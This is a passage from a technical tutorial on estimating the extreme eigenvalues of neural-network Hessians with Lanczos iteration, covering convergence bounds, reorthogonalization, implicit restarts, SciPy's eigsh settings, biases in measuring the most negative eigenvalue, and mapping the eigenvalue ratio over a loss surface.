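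To isolate an eigenvalue, the polynomial p must be large at that eigenvalue and small at all the others. This is relatively easy at either end of the spectrum, because a polynomial that stays small across an interval can grow very quickly just outside it. An eigenvalue in the middle requires a narrow peak with small values on both sides, which takes a much higher degree. Lanczos iteration therefore converges to the eigenvalues at both ends before those in the middle.

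In *Deep Curvature Suite*, Granziol, Wan and Garipov (2019) show that m steps of Lanczos iteration can produce Ritz values across the whole spectrum, contrary to the common belief that the steps find the m largest eigenvalues. They ran 30 steps on a random symmetric matrix with 10,000 rows, whose eigenvalues were spread evenly on either side of zero. The Ritz values covered the whole range, including the negative eigenvalue of largest magnitude.

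The two ends of the spectrum can converge at different speeds, though. After two steps in the example, p has degree one and so has only one root. When the target is the largest eigenvalue, 10, a root near 0 suppresses all three unwanted eigenvalues because it is close to each of them. When the target is −1, the root must be near 10 to suppress the largest eigenvalue, which leaves no root to separate −1 from 0 and 1. Placing the root at 10 gives the combination Hv − 10v, whose curvature of −0.13 is close to the ordinary average of −1, 0 and 1.

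Kaniel, Paige and Saad turned this argument into a bound on the error. If τ is the largest Ritz value after m steps, then

0 ≤ λmax − τ ≤ (λmax − λmin) · tan²φ / C_(m−1)(1 + 2γ)².

The terms have the following meanings:

- λmax − λmin is the width of the spectrum, the largest error that is possible.
- φ is the angle between the start vector and the eigenvector of λmax. A start vector that already points nearly the right way has a small tan φ.
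- γ = (λmax − λ₂)/(λ₂ − λmin), where λ₂ is now the second-largest eigenvalue in algebraic order. It compares the gap below λmax with the width of the rest of the spectrum.
- C_(m−1) is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree m − 1. It stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, and outside that interval it grows faster than any other polynomial of the same degree that does so. The first two after C₀ = 1 are C₁(x) = x and C₂(x) = 2x² − 1.

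The proof uses a Chebyshev polynomial for p, shifted and scaled so that the interval from λmin to λ₂ maps onto the interval from −1 to 1. The weight of each unwanted eigenvalue is then at most cᵢ², while the weight of λmax is c₁² C_(m−1)(1 + 2γ)². The unwanted cᵢ² sum to c₁² tan²φ, and each unwanted eigenvalue is at most λmax − λmin below λmax, which gives the bound.

In the example, λ₂ = 1 and γ = 9/2, so 1 + 2γ = 10. The start vector makes an angle of 60 degrees with every eigenvector, so tan²φ = 3.

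| Products | Ritz values | Bound on error in λmax | Error in λmax | Error in λmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 33 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | −0.134, 9.809 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.847, 0.779, 9.9993 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 0.15 |
| 4 | −1, 0, 1, 10 | 0.000002 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth product gives all the eigenvalues exactly, because four independent vectors span the whole space. A network's Hessian is far too large to compute one product per dimension, and the bound shows how close the estimates can get to the true eigenvalues with fewer products.

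The same bound holds for λmin with the two ends of the spectrum swapped. The gap is then between −1 and 0, and the rest of the spectrum runs from 0 to 10, so γ is only 0.1. Once the Chebyshev polynomial is growing steadily, each extra product reduces the bound for λmax by a factor of about 400 and the bound for λmin by a factor of about 3.5.

Lanczos iteration converges faster than power iteration because, for small γ, the growth of the Chebyshev polynomial depends on √γ. If a spectrum runs from 0 to λmax and the second-largest eigenvalue is 0.99λmax, reducing the error by a factor of a million takes about 35 further matrix-vector products with Lanczos iteration and about 690 with power iteration.

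The angle φ has only a modest effect on the number of Lanczos products needed. A random start vector in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular eigenvector, and tan²φ is typically about d. For 168 million weights and the same spectrum, this factor adds about 47 products. The iteration would never find the wanted eigenvector from a start vector exactly perpendicular to it, but a random start vector has essentially no chance of being exactly perpendicular.

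The square root also leads Meterez and colleagues to expect that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λmax/m². Their 1,200 steps should therefore reach eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest, while 20 steps would reach only about 1/400 of the largest. They found wider error bands for the full Hessian than for the Gauss-Newton matrix, and attribute this to the Hessian's negative eigenvalues. Lanczos iteration has to resolve both ends of the Hessian's spectrum before it reaches the eigenvalues near zero, which in their estimate halves the effective number of steps.

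### Rounding errors and ghost eigenvalues

The three-term recurrence needs only the last two basis vectors, so in principle a program could discard the others. But rounding errors gradually make the vectors lose their orthogonality.

Rounding errors become a problem in Lanczos iteration when the subspace nearly contains an exact eigenvector. The remainder r can then be very small, and because it is the difference between much larger vectors, rounding errors make up much of it. Dividing r by β_j scales up these errors along with the rest of the vector. As a result, the new basis vector can have a small component along an eigenvector already found. Later multiplications by H enlarge that component, as in power iteration, and eventually a second copy of the same eigenvalue appears in T.

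Researchers call these copies ghost eigenvalues. The four-dimensional example is an extreme case. After four steps the remainder should be exactly zero, but in double precision it may be a vector of rounding errors about 10⁻¹⁵ long. If the program divides by that length, it gets an essentially random unit vector and starts finding 10, 1, 0 and −1 again. Sorensen credits Christopher Paige with identifying the phenomenon and giving the first rigorous analysis of it, in 1971.

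A ghost duplicates a true eigenvalue, so it does not make λmax or λmin wrong. But it makes eigenvalue counts too high, and it uses up Hessian-vector products that could have improved the estimate at the other end of the spectrum.

The direct remedy is full reorthogonalization. After each step, the program subtracts from r its components along all earlier basis vectors, usually twice, because the first subtraction introduces rounding errors. Selective methods do this only when it seems necessary. *Krylov methods for the Hessian* describes a simple test, which is to repeat the subtraction only if r is shorter than about 0.7 times the length of Hv_j. A third approach is to let ghosts appear and try to identify them afterwards.

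When Meterez and colleagues tested the plain recurrence on their language model, it quickly lost accuracy at around 100 steps, regardless of the number format, so they used full reorthogonalization for all 1,200 steps. Storing the basis in a 16-bit format reduced accuracy, while 64-bit numbers were no better than 32-bit ones.

Their experience suggests caution with software defaults. The Hessian library documented in the guide *Numerical stability* reorthogonalizes by default in runs of up to 50 steps but not in longer ones, which need it most. The guide advises leaving reorthogonalization on for Hessians with many nearly equal eigenvalues, which it says are common in transformers.

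Full reorthogonalization adds little arithmetic but requires a lot of memory. Meterez and colleagues computed each Hessian-vector product over 10 million tokens of text, so by a rough count the extra subtractions for the whole run took less arithmetic than a single product. But the program had to store all 1,200 basis vectors, each with one entry for every weight. For a model with 150 million weights outside its embedding layers, these vectors occupied about 750 GB, spread over 16 H100 GPUs.

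Meterez and colleagues needed such a large basis because they were studying small eigenvalues deep inside the spectrum. A convexity check requires only the eigenvalues at the two ends, so the Lanczos iteration can discard most of the basis as it runs.

### Implicit restarts

Restarting replaces one long Lanczos run with a series of short ones, each beginning from a better start vector. If the start vector were a combination of exactly k eigenvectors, Lanczos iteration would finish after k steps, with a remainder of zero and k exact eigenvalues. Each restart is therefore meant to bring the start vector closer to such a combination.

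An explicit restart computes a new start vector and then builds a new basis from the beginning. In 1992, Danny Sorensen introduced the implicit restart, which takes less computation. It gets the new start vector and the first part of its basis from vectors already in memory. Li and colleagues used Lanczos iteration with implicit restarts for their convexity maps.

Calvetti, Reichel and Sorensen (1994), in *An Implicitly Restarted Lanczos Method for Large Symmetric Eigenvalue Problems*, describe the version for symmetric matrices. To find k eigenvalues with a basis of m = k + p vectors, it works as follows:

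1. Run m Lanczos steps to get V and T.
2. Compute the Ritz values and their Ritz estimates, and stop if the estimates are small enough.
3. Divide the Ritz values into the k that best match the wanted end of the spectrum and the p others. Call the unwanted ones the shifts μ₁, …, μ_p.
4. For each shift μ in turn, factor T − μI into QR, where Q has perpendicular unit columns and R is zero below its diagonal. (This R has nothing to do with the part of the Hessian called R.) Replace T with RQ + μI, and V with VQ.
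5. Keep the first k columns of V and the top left k × k block of T, and discard the rest.
6. Run p more Lanczos steps to return to m vectors, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 is the shifted QR method, a standard way to find the eigenvalues of a small matrix. It doesn't change the eigenvalues of T, because RQ + μI = QᵀTQ. It also keeps T in the same form, with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it.

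The effect on the start vector follows from the Lanczos recurrence. Written for all the columns at once, the recurrence states that HV equals VT plus a remainder that appears only in the last column. Subtracting μV from both sides gives

(H − μI)V = V(T − μI) + remainder = VQR + remainder.

The first column has no remainder. On the left, it is (H − μI)v₁. On the right, R has only one nonzero entry in its first column, so VQR contributes a multiple of the first column of VQ, which is the new start vector. The new start vector is therefore (H − μI)v₁ scaled to length one. Repeating the argument for all p shifts gives a vector proportional to

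ψ(H)v₁, where ψ(λ) = (λ − μ₁)(λ − μ₂)…(λ − μ_p).

The restart multiplies each component cᵢ of the start vector by ψ(λᵢ), which is close to zero for eigenvalues near a shift. This filters out the unwanted eigenvectors without any new Hessian-vector products.

The discarding in step 5 works because each shift spreads the remainder only one column further to the left. After p shifts, the remainder has reached column k but no earlier column, so the first k columns form a valid Lanczos basis for the new start vector, with a remainder only in column k. Each cycle needs p new products, compared with k + p for an explicit restart with the same start vector. Memory use stays fixed at m basis vectors, few enough for full reorthogonalization to be practical.

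The example shows how the method works with the smallest possible basis. Suppose the program wants only λmin and stores two basis vectors, so k = 1 and p = 1. After two products the Ritz values are −0.134 and 9.809, and the program uses 9.809 as its shift. The new start vector is (0.011, −0.517, −0.575, −0.634). Its component along the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue has fallen from 0.5 to 0.011, and the other three are slightly larger than before. The program then continues with one product per cycle:

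| Products | Lowest Ritz value, full basis | Lowest Ritz value, two vectors | Next shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.134 | −0.134 | 9.81 |
| 3 | −0.847 | −0.776 | 0.90 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.868 | 8.37 |
| 5 | (finished) | −0.924 | 1.58 |

The restarted method saves memory but needs more matrix-vector products, because a shift can enlarge a component that an earlier shift suppressed. The second shift, 0.90, suppresses the component for the eigenvalue 1 but enlarges the component for 10, because 10 is far from 0.90. The large eigenvalue then reappears in T as a Ritz value of 8.37, and the program has to use another shift to suppress it again.

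Calvetti and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger scale when they looked for the two smallest eigenvalues of a 100 × 100 matrix whose eigenvalues were evenly spaced between almost 0 and 1. With unwanted Ritz values as shifts, the method found neither in 80 cycles, or about 480 matrix-vector products. Approximations to the two largest eigenvalues kept returning as shifts, so the method did little to filter out the rest of the unwanted spectrum.

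They also tried Leja points, which are shifts spread over the whole interval of unwanted eigenvalues. The program places each new point to maximize the product of its distances from all earlier points, including those from previous cycles. With these shifts, the method found both eigenvalues in 92 products. The difference was smaller on a random 100 × 100 matrix, where finding the four smallest eigenvalues took 124 products instead of 185. These tests used very small bases, and a larger basis provides more shifts per cycle.

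Unwanted Ritz values are still a common choice of shifts, and they often work well. In *On the Convergence of an Implicitly Restarted Arnoldi Method*, Lehoucq shows that implicit restarting is equivalent to power iteration on several vectors at once, with an additional step that speeds up convergence. He proves that the method can converge superlinearly, meaning that the error can shrink by a larger factor with each cycle.

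### ARPACK and SciPy's eigsh

Most researchers use implicit restarts through ARPACK, a public Fortran package that Sorensen and his colleagues wrote. The Python library SciPy provides it as the function eigsh, which accepts any routine that multiplies a vector by the matrix, such as a Hessian-vector product.

The user chooses the number of eigenvalues k and which part of the spectrum they should come from. SciPy offers five options:

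| Option | Eigenvalues it looks for | Result for diag(10, 1, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| LM | largest in magnitude | 10 (k = 1) |
| SM | smallest in magnitude | 0 (k = 1) |
| LA | algebraically largest | 10 (k = 1) |
| SA | algebraically smallest | −1 (k = 1) |
| BE | half from each end | −1 and 10 (k = 2) |

Measuring the eigenvalue ratio requires either one run with LA (largest algebraic) and another with SA (smallest algebraic), or a single run with BE (both ends) and k = 2. The default is LM (largest magnitude), which with k = 1 finds only the extreme eigenvalue with the larger magnitude, as power iteration does. SM (smallest magnitude) is easy to confuse with SA, but it finds the eigenvalues closest to zero. For a network's Hessian, these correspond to some of the flattest directions and don't show how negative the curvature gets.

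*Sparse eigenvalue problems with ARPACK*, a tutorial by Vanderplas and Ravasi, shows how eigsh can struggle at the lower end of the spectrum. They used a 100 × 100 matrix with only positive eigenvalues, the largest about 30.6 and the three smallest about 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.014. With LM, eigsh easily found the three largest. With SM, it stopped with an error after about 1,000 iterations, having found none of the three smallest, but it succeeded when they raised the limit to 5,000. Since all the eigenvalues were positive, the smallest in magnitude were also the algebraically smallest. So the difficulty came from the gaps between them, which were tiny compared with the width of the spectrum, and such gaps can slow SA too.

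Several default settings also matter for large networks. SciPy stores 20 basis vectors when k is 9 or less, and its documentation recommends using more than 2k. For the 168 million weights of Meterez and colleagues' model, 20 vectors take about 13 GB in 32-bit numbers. The default iteration limit is ten times the number of rows, or more than a billion for that model. In practice, the user has to set a lower limit. If eigsh reaches the limit, it raises an error, but the user can still retrieve any eigenvalues that have converged.

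Before SciPy 1.17, repeated runs could also give slightly different results because ARPACK set its random seeds internally. That version replaced the Fortran code with a C translation, which lets users supply a random number generator and reproduce a run exactly.

curvlinops' *Eigenvalues*, a worked example in that library's documentation, compares eigsh with power iteration on a small network's Hessian. The network has 88 weights, so the example can also compute all the eigenvalues directly as a check. The three largest are 1.411, 1.428 and 1.494, close enough together to slow power iteration down. The results were:

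| Method | Products for the top three eigenvalues | Relative tolerance in the accuracy check |
|---|---|---|
| eigsh | 21 | 0.01 percent |
| Power iteration | 72 | 2 percent |

The eigsh function used fewer than a third as many Hessian-vector products as power iteration and gave more accurate answers. However, it stores 20 basis vectors by default, so its 21 products left room for hardly any restarting. The comparison therefore mainly shows the advantage of Lanczos iteration itself over power iteration. It also covers only the three eigenvalues of largest magnitude, all of them positive, so it doesn't show how many products are needed to find λmin.

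## Why the most negative eigenvalue is hard to measure

Lanczos iteration usually needs far more Hessian-vector products to find λmin than to find λmax, because it converges more slowly when the gap between an extreme eigenvalue and its nearest neighbor is small. In trained networks, this gap tends to be wide at the top of the spectrum and narrow at the bottom.

### The gap at each end

Meterez and colleagues summarize earlier work on image classifiers as finding that the Hessian has a few large, isolated eigenvalues, roughly one for each class, and a dense bulk of smaller ones. λmax is the largest of the isolated eigenvalues, while λmin usually lies at the lower edge of the bulk, close to many other eigenvalues.

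Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, measured the largest and most negative Hessian eigenvalues for ResNet-56, an image classifier with skip connections and 855,770 weights. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, these were λmax = 5007.9 and λmin = −16.4. They computed only these two eigenvalues, so the following calculation assumes that the second-largest is 4000 and the second most negative is −15.

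Suppose the error must be at most a millionth of the spectrum's width of 5024.3, or about 0.005. For a random start vector, tan²φ is about 855,770, so the square of the Chebyshev polynomial in the convergence bound must reach 855,770 × 10⁶, and the polynomial itself must reach about 925,000.

| | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme eigenvalue | 5007.9 | −16.4 |
| Assumed neighbor | 4000 | −15 |
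| Gap | 1007.9 | 1.4 |
| γ (gap divided by the rest of the width) | 0.25 | 0.00028 |
| Growth of the polynomial per product | × 2.6 | × 1.034 |
| Products needed | about 15 | about 430 |

The count for the most negative eigenvalue depends heavily on the value assumed for the neighboring eigenvalue. It would be about 200 if that value were −10 and about 1,600 if it were −16.3.

These counts also assume that the program keeps every basis vector. For ResNet-56, 430 vectors in 32-bit numbers take about 1.5 GB, which fits easily on one GPU. For the language model of Meterez and colleagues, which has 168 million weights, the same number of vectors would take about 290 GB. Restarting reduces memory use but requires more Hessian-vector products.

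Alain and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in practice. For their digit classifier, finding the 20 largest eigenvalues took much less computation than finding the 3 smallest.

The rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λmax/m² suggests that a short run could easily go wrong. If 20 steps count as only 10 because the run has to resolve both ends of the spectrum, they resolve eigenvalues down to about 50 for ResNet-56, three times the magnitude of λmin. Meterez and colleagues were concerned with the eigenvalues near zero, and λmin, at −16.4, is nearly one of these on this scale.

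A start vector at 45 degrees to the wanted eigenvector would reduce the count at the bottom from about 430 to about 230. Researchers who measure a network repeatedly during training might therefore start each run from the previous eigenvector. This should work better for λmax than for λmin. Alain and colleagues computed the top eigenvector at several moments in training and found that the curvature along each one followed λmax throughout. The curvature along a bottom eigenvector was negative when they computed that eigenvector but positive at many other times.

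The narrow gap may be part of the reason. A change to the Hessian can turn an eigenvector substantially once it is about as large as the gap between that eigenvector's eigenvalue and the nearest one. With the assumed neighbors, a change of size 1.4 could turn the bottom eigenvector this much, while it would take a change of about 1,000 to do the same to the top one.

### Detecting negative curvature without knowing the gap

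The gap matters less when a rough value is enough. The curvature along a Ritz vector that mixes the eigenvectors for −16.4 and −15 lies between those two numbers, so it gives λmin to within 9 percent.

Royer (2024), in *Minimum Eigenvalue Routines and Nonconvex Optimization*, presents a bound that doesn't involve the gap, based on a 1992 theorem by Kuczyński and Woźniakowski. Let M be an upper limit on the magnitude of all the eigenvalues, ε a curvature threshold (no longer a step size), and δ an acceptable probability of failure. Lanczos iteration starts from a random vector and takes

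J = ½ ln(3d/δ²) √(M/ε)

steps, rounded up. It then either has a direction with curvature −ε/2 or lower, or can certify with probability at least 1 − δ that λmin > −ε.

If λmax is the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, M can equal λmax, and ε/M is then a threshold for the eigenvalue ratio. With δ = 5 percent, the bound gives these numbers of products:

| Threshold ratio | 855,770 weights | 168 million weights |
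|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 104 | 131 |
| 0.001 | 329 | 412 |
| 0.0001 | 1,038 | 1,302 |

The size of the network has little effect on the amount of computation needed. The computation grows with the square root of M/ε, so reducing the threshold ε tenfold roughly triples it. For power iteration, it grows in proportion to M/ε, so the same reduction multiplies it by ten.

For ResNet-56, setting ε = 16.4 gives 182 products, which is enough to find a direction with curvature −8.2 or lower with at least 95 percent probability. Showing that the surface curves downward therefore takes less than half as many products as measuring λmin precisely. Royer notes that the guarantees assume exact arithmetic.

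Royer also describes a version that uses conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving linear systems whose matrix has only positive eigenvalues. This version adds ε/2 to every eigenvalue of H and runs conjugate gradients on a system with the shifted matrix and a random right-hand side. If it finds a direction where the shifted matrix has zero or negative curvature, H has curvature −ε/2 or lower along that direction. The method has the same bound on the number of steps as Lanczos iteration and stores only a few vectors, but it only tests λmin against a chosen threshold and doesn't estimate its value.

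### Two routes to λmin

The direct way to compute λmin is to request the algebraically smallest eigenvalue with the SA option in SciPy's eigsh. The BE option has the advantage of finding both ends of the spectrum in one run. Both ends share a Krylov subspace, so a run long enough for λmin also gives λmax with almost no extra computation.

For small eigenvalues, SciPy's documentation suggests a "shift-invert" mode, which uses the inverse of H − σI, where σ is a number near the wanted eigenvalue. Inversion widens the gaps between eigenvalues near σ. But a program that doesn't store H has to solve a linear system each time it multiplies by this inverse, and each solve takes many Hessian-vector products.

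The indirect route uses only searches for the eigenvalue of largest magnitude. Böttcher and Wheeler's algorithm works as follows:

1. Define a function that returns Hv for any vector v.
2. Use it to find the eigenvalue of H with the largest magnitude, λ₁, and its eigenvector.
3. Define a second function that returns Hv − λ₁v. This is the product of v with the shifted matrix H − λ₁I.
4. Find the eigenvalue of the shifted matrix with the largest magnitude, μ, and its eigenvector.
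5. Add the shift back to get λ₂ = μ + λ₁.
6. If λ₁ is positive, return λ₁ as λmax and λ₂ as λmin. Otherwise, return λ₂ as λmax and λ₁ as λmin.

Subtracting λ₁I from the Hessian lowers every eigenvalue by λ₁ and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. λ₁ becomes zero, and the eigenvalue at the other end of the spectrum now has the largest magnitude. For ResNet-56, λ₁ is 5007.9, so λmin moves from −16.4 to −5024.3. The program finds −5024.3 and adds 5007.9 to recover −16.4.

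The first eigenvalue doesn't have to be accurate, because the program subtracts it and later adds the same number back. Subtracting any number above the midpoint of λmin and λmax, which is about 2,496 here, turns λmin into the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude.

Shifting does not make λmin easier to find with Lanczos iteration. The shifted product is a linear combination of Hv and v, so it generates the same Krylov subspace as H from the same start vector, as Royer points out. The Ritz values and the eigenvalues all move by the same amount, so the gaps stay the same. Finding λmin still takes about 430 Hessian-vector products, in addition to the 15 or so for λ₁.

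Power iteration does need the shift, because without it the method would never find λmin. But convergence is still extremely slow, because the neighboring eigenvalue, −5022.9 after the shift, has 99.97 percent of the target's magnitude. Reaching the same accuracy could take about 49,000 Hessian-vector products.

### What a relative tolerance allows

The shift doesn't affect the gaps, but it does affect when the solver stops. ARPACK accepts a Ritz value once its Ritz estimate is at most a chosen tolerance times the Ritz value's magnitude, according to comments in Octave's *dsaupd.f*, a copy of one of ARPACK's source files. The estimate is the length of the residual Hx − τx. The shift raises the Ritz value's magnitude from 16.4 to 5024.3, so the same tolerance allows a larger residual.

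The table shows the residuals that different tolerances allow, with their size relative to |λmin| in parentheses. The last column is for DenseNet-121, another classifier that Böttcher and Wheeler measured, with extreme eigenvalues of 1937.5 and −109.1.

| Tolerance | ResNet-56, direct | ResNet-56, shifted | DenseNet-121, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.16 (1%) | 50 (306%) | 20 (19%) |
| 10⁻³ | 0.016 (0.1%) | 5.0 (31%) | 2.0 (1.9%) |
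| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0016 (0.01%) | 0.50 (3.1%) | 0.20 (0.19%) |

Shifting by λmax multiplies the relative residual by 1 + |λmax/λmin|, so the tolerance has to be tighter when |λmin| is smaller relative to λmax. Keeping the residual within 1 percent of |λmin| requires a tolerance of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for ResNet-56 and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for DenseNet-121.

The sharper error bound, which divides the square of the residual by the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue, doesn't help here. With a residual of 5 and a distance of about 1.4, it gives about 18, which is larger than the residual.

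At a tolerance of 10⁻², even the sign of λmin is uncertain. The solver could accept a shifted Ritz value of −5000 with a residual of 50. Adding the shift back would give an estimate of +7.9, and the point would seem to have no negative curvature.

SciPy's default tolerance of zero means machine precision, at which the shift does little harm. The shift becomes a problem when users loosen the tolerance to save time, which is tempting when computing λmin takes hundreds of Hessian-vector products.

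The direct route has the opposite problem, a stopping test that is about 300 times stricter for λmin than for λmax in ResNet-56 and gets stricter as λmin approaches zero. This may have added to the computation that Alain and colleagues needed for the negative eigenvalues, since they also used eigsh. They attributed the extra computation to the smaller magnitude of these eigenvalues. Magnitude alone doesn't affect how fast Lanczos iteration converges, since a shift can change the magnitude without changing the Krylov subspace, but it does affect when a relative stopping test is satisfied.

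Some solvers use a loose convergence test for λmin even without a shift. *Python Interface*, part of the manual for the eigenvalue library PRIMME, defines convergence as a residual below the tolerance times the largest eigenvalue magnitude. At a tolerance of 10⁻³, this test again allows a residual of 5 for ResNet-56.

Such a test is reasonable if the goal is to estimate the eigenvalue ratio. A residual of 5 corresponds to 0.001 in the ratio, which is small enough to distinguish 0.003 from 0.3 but too large to measure a ratio of 0.003 precisely.

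### Stopping early makes the surface look more convex

The lowest Ritz value cannot be below λmin, and more steps never raise it. A run that stops early therefore underestimates the negative curvature. It may also underestimate λmax, but that estimate usually converges much sooner. For example, if a run on ResNet-56 stopped when λmax had converged but the lowest Ritz value was only −8, the eigenvalue ratio would appear to be 0.0016 instead of 0.0033.

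Averaging several runs doesn't remove this bias, because every run's estimate is too high. The lowest estimate is therefore the best one.

A negative Ritz value proves that the loss curves downward in some direction. If the lowest Ritz value is zero or more, such a direction may still exist, and the result supports a claim about λmin only if the run was long enough for a guarantee such as Royer's to apply.

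Rounding errors in the Hessian-vector products can still push a Ritz value outside the true range. The usual Ritz estimate doesn't include these errors, because the program calculates it from the small matrix T. A separate, more accurate product with the final Ritz vector directly checks both the curvature and the residual.

### Measuring on part of the data

To save time, researchers often compute the Hessian-vector products on a subset of the training data, as Alain and colleagues did. This sampling biases the estimate of λmin in the opposite direction from early stopping.

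Suppose H_S is the Hessian of the loss on a random subset S, chosen so that every example is equally likely to be in it. The average of H_S over all such subsets is the full Hessian H. But the average of its largest eigenvalue is generally higher than λmax(H), and the average of its smallest eigenvalue is generally lower than λmin(H):

E[λmax(H_S)] ≥ λmax(H) and E[λmin(H_S)] ≤ λmin(H).

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. λmax is a convex function of H because it is the maximum of the curvatures vᵀHv, each of which is linear in H. λmin is the minimum of the same curvatures, so it is concave and the inequality reverses.

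Let u be the unit bottom eigenvector of the full Hessian H. For each subset S, λmin(H_S) is at most uᵀH_S u, because λmin(H_S) is the minimum of vᵀH_S v over all unit vectors v. The average of uᵀH_S u over subsets is uᵀHu = λmin(H), so the average of λmin(H_S) cannot be higher than λmin(H). It can be lower because the bottom eigenvector of each H_S fits the sampling noise in that subset.

The two-weight network shows the effect if it has two training examples with the same input, 1, but different answers, −1 and 3. At (a, b) = (1, 1), the eigenvalues are:

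| Data | λmax | λmin |
|---|---|---|
| Answer −1 only | 4 | −2 |
| Answer 3 only | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the two rows above | 3 | −1 |
| Both examples together | 2 | 0 |

A researcher who used only the first example would find strong negative curvature at a point where the full loss has none.

The bias is probably larger for λmin than for λmax, relative to the size of each eigenvalue. In an idealized model from random matrix theory, sampling adds independent noise to the entries of H, and the noise matrix has eigenvalues from −10 to 10. An isolated eigenvalue of 5007.9 would rise by only about 0.005. A large group of eigenvalues at zero would spread out over that range, so sampling noise alone could produce a λmin of −10.

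Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Two tests from 2026 suggest the bias can be small for language models. Meterez and colleagues compared spectra from 10 million and 100 million tokens of text and found no significant difference, even among the small eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev used 30 times as much data for Pythia-160M, up from about 1,000 examples, and the spectrum did not change meaningfully. They concluded that individual entries of the Hessian vary little from sample to sample.

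Both tests compared whole spectra, however, and two spectra can match overall even if their lowest eigenvalues differ. Even the smaller sample used by Meterez and colleagues was large, at nearly 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Neither test shows that a small batch of images is enough to measure λmin for a classifier.

The bias also makes it harder to interpret Granziol and Juarev's result for a language model with about 120 billion weights. They found extremely large negative eigenvalues after only 10 Lanczos steps, and inferred that the model had not memorized the text they used. Stopping early cannot explain these eigenvalues, since more steps could only have lowered the smallest Ritz value. But sampling noise could have made them more negative. Granziol and Juarev lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with different amounts of data, and they describe the result as only indicative.

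One way to check for this bias is to double the subset. The larger subset's Hessian is the average of the Hessians of its two halves, so by the same inequality its λmin is, on average, at least as high as the original subset's. If λmin rises noticeably, the original subset was too small.

The other check takes one pass over the full training set. The program finds the bottom Ritz vector x on the subset, then computes its curvature xᵀHx with the full Hessian. This curvature cannot be lower than the full λmin, so a negative result confirms that the full loss has negative curvature. In the two-weight case, the bottom eigenvector for the first training example has curvature −2 on that example but 0 on both examples together, so the −2 came from sampling.

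### A checklist for reporting λmin

Early stopping raises the estimate of λmin and subsampling tends to lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel and leave a plausible but unreliable number. Readers can judge a reported λmin more easily if it comes with the following details:

- the amount of data, how the researchers chose it, and whether every product used the same examples;
- how the program computed the products, in what number format, and with the network in training or evaluation mode;
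- the solver, the end of the spectrum requested, the number of stored basis vectors and the total number of products;
- the tolerance, any shift, and the quantity by which the solver multiplied the tolerance;
- the final residual ‖Hx − τx‖ from a separate product, both as a number and as a share of |λmin|;
- the lowest Ritz value halfway through the run as well as at the end, and the lowest value from any repeated runs;
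- λmin on a subset twice as large, or the curvature along x on the full training set;
- if the run found no negative eigenvalue, the threshold −ε that it could have detected and the probability of missing it.

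## Drawing a map of the eigenvalue ratio

A program that can compute λmax and λmin at one setting of the weights can repeat the calculation over a grid of settings and draw the results as a map. Li and colleagues color each grid point by a single number, the eigenvalue ratio

r = |λmin/λmax|.

At most points on a network's loss surface, λmin is negative and λmax is positive. If we ignore the slope, a short step of length t along the top eigenvector raises the loss by ½λmax t², and a step of the same length along the bottom eigenvector lowers it by ½|λmin| t². The ratio r is that drop divided by that rise.

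### What the ratio measures

λmin is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the scale of the loss. If Böttcher and Wheeler had summed ResNet-56's loss over the 50,000 training images instead of averaging it, their λmin of −16.4 would have been −820,000, but r would still have been 0.0033.

A ratio above 1 means the strongest downward curvature exceeds the strongest upward curvature. The ratio depends only on the two extreme eigenvalues, so it doesn't measure how many directions curve downward. A Hessian with eigenvalues 10, 0, 0 and −0.1 has the same ratio as one with eigenvalues 10, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. *The Goldilocks zone* (2018) counts directions instead, using the share of positive eigenvalues on randomly oriented, low-dimensional planes.

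The absolute value discards the sign of λmin. Extreme eigenvalues of 10 and −1 give r = 0.1, and so do 10 and 1, although the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues in the second case. The ratio is also undefined if λmax is zero. If λmax is negative, r is at least 1, but there is no upward curvature to compare with.

The signed ratio λmin/λmax avoids most of this ambiguity. It is negative if the surface curves both ways, between 0 and 1 if every eigenvalue is positive, and 1 or more if every eigenvalue is negative. (A value of exactly 1 could mean either that all the eigenvalues are equal and positive or that they are equal and negative.)

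The eigenvalue ratio r resembles a condition number but measures something different. The condition number of a symmetric matrix is its largest eigenvalue magnitude divided by its smallest, and it measures how stretched a valley is. For eigenvalues 10, 1, 0 and −1, the condition number is infinite because one eigenvalue is zero, while r is 0.1. If all the eigenvalues are positive, r is the reciprocal of the condition number, so a tiny r indicates a very elongated bowl rather than one that is close to losing its convexity.

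Some researchers report the inverse, |λmax/λmin|, which becomes very large when λmin is close to zero. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) follows a network through a plateau in training. At a representative point on the plateau, λmax is about 2.8 and λmin about −0.005, so the inverse ratio is about 560. Its average over the plateau is 12,100, because a few checkpoints with λmin near zero can dominate the average. With λmin in the numerator, those checkpoints would contribute values near zero.

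### The mapping procedure

The map needs a trained network and two directions in weight space. Li and colleagues' procedure works as follows:

1. Train the network and save its weights θ*.
2. Draw two random directions, δ and η, with one Gaussian random number for each weight.
3. Rescale each direction by filter normalization, and set its entries for the batch normalization parameters to zero.
4. Choose a grid of values for two coordinates, α and β.
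5. At each grid point, set the weights to θ* + αδ + βη and compute λmax and λmin of the full Hessian there.
6. Color the point by |λmin/λmax|.

Filter normalization replaces each filter of a random direction d with

d_{i,j} ← (d_{i,j} / ‖d_{i,j}‖) ‖θ*_{i,j}‖,

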